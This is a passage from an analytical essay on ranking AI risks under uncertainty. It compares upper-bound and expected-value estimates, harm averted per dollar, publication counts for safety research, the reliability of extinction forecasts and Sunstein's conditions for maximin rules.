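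It is less clear that anyone uses high estimates to rank AI hazards. A developer that adds safeguards to a model because it cannot rule out danger is screening hazards rather than ranking them. Saeri and colleagues did rank hazards, but they averaged the experts' probabilities instead of taking upper bounds. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

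| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | The same with pragmatic countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Average severity is a poor measure of expected harm, because each step on the scale represents far more harm than the one below. Level 3 means 1 to 99 casualties, and level 5 means more than a million deaths. A hazard that is certain to reach level 3 has an average severity of 3. So does a hazard with an even chance of being negligible (level 1) or catastrophic (level 5), although it would kill more than 500,000 people on average. The chance of catastrophe is a better guide to expected harm, and it ranks the risks differently.

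That chance may still be uneven across hazards. A loss of $100 billion also counted as a catastrophe. At the value Righetti put on a death, that loss equals about 12,000 deaths, so a hazard that mainly costs money can qualify with about an eightieth of the harm required of one that mainly kills people. The experts also rated only risks in their own fields, and they may be especially worried about those. When everyone could choose their top concerns from the whole list, relying too much on AI came 8th, although specialists had ranked it 20th by severity.

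Estimates can also be too low. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that companies will have a reason to produce artificially low estimates if regulators base important decisions on them. If companies estimated some hazards and independent researchers estimated others, these low estimates would distort a ranking of the hazards as much as exaggerated ones do.

### Three hazards

Suppose an agency faces three hazards, each with a lognormal distribution of possible losses. P is well understood, and Q is less so. R will probably do very little harm but has a small chance of doing an enormous amount. Many people think of the risk of an AI catastrophe this way.

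| Hazard | Median loss | σ | Mean loss | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 0.5 | 113 | 228 |
| Q | 10 | 2 | 74 | 268 |
| R | 1 | 4 | 2,981 | 721 |

If the agency ranks the hazards by their 95th percentiles, it will deal with Q before P, although Q's expected loss is about a third smaller. Nichols and Zeckhauser described this mistake.

By contrast, the upper bound understates R. It makes R look about three times as bad as P, when R's expected loss is 26 times as large. R is so uncertain that its mean is above its 95th percentile. An agency that switched from upper bounds to expected values would worry less about Q and much more about R. An agency that switched to medians would rank R last.

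However, R's mean is very sensitive to assumptions about extreme losses. About 99 percent of it comes from the worst 5 percent of outcomes. If σ were 3 instead of 4, the mean would fall from 2,981 to 90, which is below P's. If σ were 4 but losses were capped at 1,000, the mean would fall to about 76, also below P's, while the 95th percentile would still be 721. With no past catastrophes to learn from, analysts can hardly tell a σ of 3 from a σ of 4, so they could estimate R's mean as either far above P's or below it without contradicting any evidence.

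### Harm averted per dollar

Even a perfect ranking of risks does not show where to spend money, because some risks are much easier to reduce than others. Suppose $10 million would cut the loss from P by 50 percent, from Q by 60 percent and from R by 1 percent.

| Hazard | Reduction for $10 million | Expected harm averted | Harm averted as estimated from the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 57 | 114 |
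| Q | 60% | 44 | 161 |
| R | 1% | 30 | 7 |

An official who spends the money on the largest expected loss will choose R and avert 30 units of harm, while one who calculates benefits from upper bounds will choose Q and avert 44. The best choice is P, which averts 57. But if $10 million could cut R by 2 percent instead of 1, R would be the best choice.

Saeri and colleagues cite the international standard ISO 31000 as advising organisations to divide their effort in proportion to expected harm. In this example, that rule would give R 94 percent of the budget even if nobody knew how to reduce the harm from R. A better rule is to spend each additional dollar where it prevents the most harm.

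The survey's estimates with countermeasures are a step towards this. The experts expected pragmatic efforts to reduce the chance of a catastrophe from competition by about 10 percentage points, as much as for dangerous capabilities, which started with a higher chance. But the researchers did not ask about costs or specify the countermeasures, so the experts may have imagined different ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists as unsolved how to compare AI risks and how to choose between competing goals when the effects are hard to quantify.

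### How researchers divide their effort

If worst-case estimates were already misdirecting effort, speculative hazards should be getting more attention than better-understood ones. This is hard to check because there seems to be no public breakdown of safety spending or staff by hazard, and the available studies mostly count publications.

The largest count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. A language model used titles and abstracts to classify 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety research. The table shows some of the topics.

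| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work internally) | 657 |
| Training models to behave as intended | 457 |
| Resistance to inputs designed to fool models | 298 |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) | 286 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Biological risk | 3 |

Most of these topics are methods rather than hazards. Interpretability might help detect deception, prevent misuse or make a medical model more reliable, so nobody can assign those 657 papers to one risk. The count also leaves out company reports, workshop papers and blog posts. The last row therefore doesn't show that biological risk is neglected.

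AI safety research has shifted from theory towards practical work, which does not fit the idea that speculation is crowding out practical work. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that papers on agent foundations, the most theoretical topic, fell from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025, while papers on robustness, defence, controlling capabilities and modelling threats rose from 18 to 60 percent. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces the field's history through a set of events, and the share of those events concerning foundations and strategy fell from 67 percent in 2005–2013 to 6 percent in 2024–2026.

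Some poorly understood hazards get very little attention. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. More than 2,000 were about AI safety, but only 10 dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health. The search found two papers on addiction to AI and none on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. Keyword searches miss papers that use other words, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

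Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that researchers prefer to study hazards that are easy to identify and measure. A test can flag a violent image or a racist sentence immediately, while a decline in critical thinking may take years to notice. They also blame regulation, commercial incentives, the pressure to publish and industry's influence over academic research, though they acknowledge that these explanations are largely their impressions. If they are right about measurement, this bias is the opposite of the one Nichols and Zeckhauser found at EPA, where the least understood risks had the most exaggerated estimates.

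*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that companies' publications similarly concentrate on pre-release alignment and testing, and give low priority to risks that appear after deployment. It counted 255 safety and reliability papers among 1,272 company papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. But publications may be a poor guide to companies' work. A commenter discussing *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that companies publish little of their research on advanced language models, so outsiders can't tell what share of it concerns safety.

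### Restrictions, substitutes and false alarms

High estimates could do damage by persuading governments or companies to restrict useful technology, even if they don't change how researchers spend their time. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argued in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that the Food and Drug Administration worries too much about approving a harmful drug and too little about failing to approve a useful one, partly because it wants to avoid blame. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake, because people harmed by a model can complain, while people who would have benefited from an unreleased model don't know what they missed.

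Restrictions can also push people towards substitutes, as with the two pesticides in the 1986 article. If a company withholds a model because it cannot rule out misuse, some customers will switch to a competitor whose safeguards may be weaker. The restriction reduces total risk only if the competitor's model is less dangerous or attracts few of those customers. A worst-case estimate for the withheld model alone is not enough to determine whether total risk falls.

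Nichols and Zeckhauser also feared that officials would stop listening to assessors who "always cry wolf". There is little evidence that this has happened with AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern about nearer harms, such as job loss or damage to mental health. But they attribute the lack of sustained action to people avoiding thoughts of death and finding exponential growth hard to imagine, neither of which is a reaction to past false alarms.

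Warnings of catastrophe do not seem to make people forget about present problems either. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain (University of Zurich, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, 2025). Headlines about AI catastrophes made participants more afraid of catastrophe, but they were still more worried about present harms such as biased decisions and job losses. This is good evidence against one kind of crowding out, but the experiments did not test what happens after years of warnings, or how an official with a fixed budget would react.

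### Catastrophes are different

Nichols and Zeckhauser set aside the fear of catastrophe partly because most carcinogens cause few cancers, but an AI disaster could kill millions. EPA can also tighten a limit that proves too loose, although some people will already have been harmed, whereas nobody could correct a mistake that led to human extinction. This is a strong reason to act before the evidence is complete, and perhaps to give the loss extra weight, but not to overstate its probability.

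AI catastrophes are also likely to be correlated. The experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If the 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. The researchers warn against this calculation because the same event could count under several of the risks. An AI-designed virus, for instance, could involve both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and competition might have led a company to release the model too early.

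Because the hazards are correlated, ranking them one by one is misleading. A measure that slightly reduces ten of them may avert more harm than the best measure against any single one. Better protection against model theft could do this, because a stolen model might be useful for cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development. An agency that gave each hazard its own budget could overlook such a measure.

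Expected values also can't be used to compare hazards if the loss is infinite. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that a model is safe, notes that the severity of an existential catastrophe "would appear to be infinite" in a standard risk assessment. A hazard with a 1 in 10 chance of causing extinction would then have the same infinite expected loss as one with a 1 in a billion chance. To compare them, an analyst has to put a finite value on extinction or look only at the probabilities.

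### Are the probabilities good enough?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base decisions on forecasts of human extinction from AI. They considered three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to AI causing extinction. The second is to use theory, as astronomers do when they combine physics with observations of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, but people's estimates vary enormously.

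Their main example was a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts gave estimates from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median estimate among superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, was 0.38 percent.

A forecaster's good record does not show that their estimates of such rare events are right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 percent. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which was better.

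They also thought the estimates were probably too high. People who fear AI are more likely to study it, and the scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. They concluded that an unsure forecaster should report a number near the top of their range. But as they admit in a footnote, the rule rewards reporting the mean. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 1 percent does best by reporting 0.505 percent. That is 50 times the lower figure, but it is the expected value, not an exaggeration. Their argument about who chooses to study AI is stronger.

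Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that help across a range of possible risks, even if the risk is negligible, and opposed restrictions on AI development. A reader replied that uncertainty cuts both ways, so governments should also check that their policies work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a judgement about how likely an unprecedented event is, but they left the argument for a later essay.

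In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, defended the use of probabilities for unique events. Hickman argued that probabilities let people see who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they complement scenario planning. This is convincing for forecasts that people can check within a few years, but it does not solve the problem of very rare events.

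Later results also weakened Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that superforecasters deserve more trust than AI experts. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Predicting test scores differs from predicting extinction, but someone who expects slow AI progress has less reason to worry about powerful AI this century.

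Whether the disagreement matters depends on the decision. With 8 billion people alive, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, and the experts' 3 percent to 240 million. A programme that reduced the risk by one part in 10,000 would prevent about 3,000 expected deaths by the first estimate and 24,000 by the second. If the same money could prevent 1,000 deaths in some other way, both groups should prefer the AI programme. If it could prevent 10,000, only the experts should. But if the true risk were one in a million, the programme would prevent less than one expected death. The effect of a programme is also almost as uncertain as the risk itself, and it could reduce the risk by one part in a million instead of one in 10,000.

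Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that a policy's effect depends on what would happen without it, which is hard to define for AI because companies already work on making their models controllable to sell them. A probability of catastrophe therefore does not show how much harm a new safety measure would prevent.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes reporting how much of an estimate comes from ignorance. For example, suppose a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6, which Lohn calls "belief", and could be as high as 4 in 6, which Lohn calls "plausibility". Someone who has to name a single probability might say 1 in 3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

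Two experts who both put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent may likewise mean different things. One may have firm evidence for that number, while the other has very little evidence, which points against catastrophe by three to one. An official who has to act today and trusts both experts equally would calculate the same expected loss from either estimate. But further research is worth much more in the second case, because the estimate could easily change.

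### When to guard against the worst case

If probabilities are too unreliable, an official might ignore them and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Economists call this the maximin rule. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called it a terrible idea for regulation in general, but listed four situations in which avoiding the worst case makes sense:

1. The worst case is very bad and not improbable.
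2. It is highly improbable, but so bad that avoiding it is still worth the cost on average.
3. Very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones.
4. Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes at all.

In the first two situations, an expected-value calculation already supports avoiding the worst case, and in the third it often will. Only the fourth, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, requires a different rule from the one Nichols and Zeckhauser proposed.

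In the later article, Sunstein suggested that AI might be such a case and asked what officials should do if so. He started from the philosopher John Rawls's view that maximin is most reasonable when people cannot estimate the probabilities, care little about what they give up, and could not accept the worst outcome. Stephen Gardiner, who applied this idea to environmental policy, added that the threat must be realistic. Otherwise, any imaginable disaster would justify precautions.

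Sunstein thought people usually care about what they give up to avoid the worst case. Strict controls on AI could mean giving up a great deal of money, health and safety. He therefore proposed that officials ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternative and how much they would lose by avoiding it, which they can often answer without probabilities. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, would absurdly ban a technology that might either bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. A ban is much more sensible if the technology might either bring slightly more than the alternative or cause a catastrophe.

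In the same discussion, he imagines a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 hazards that might be catastrophic but have unknown probabilities. It also faces as many others that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90 percent chance of happening. Removing any one hazard is expensive. Under maximin, the society would start with the possible catastrophes and might run out of money after the first, leaving nothing for the hazards that are very likely to occur. This is a more extreme form of the 1986 complaint, because maximin ignores how likely each hazard is.

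Sunstein still supported strong protection when a catastrophe is possible, nobody knows how likely it is, and waiting to learn more would be unwise. He accepted that this might sometimes mean too many precautions. He also noted that two examples earlier writers had given of when to apply maximin, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now looked badly out of date.

A company applying his two questions can justify a precaution that gives up little, such as a filter on prompts about biological weapons, without a precise probability. Stopping AI development would give up far more, possibly including new treatments for disease. A government could justify that only with at least a rough idea of how likely the catastrophe is and how much stopping would reduce the risk.
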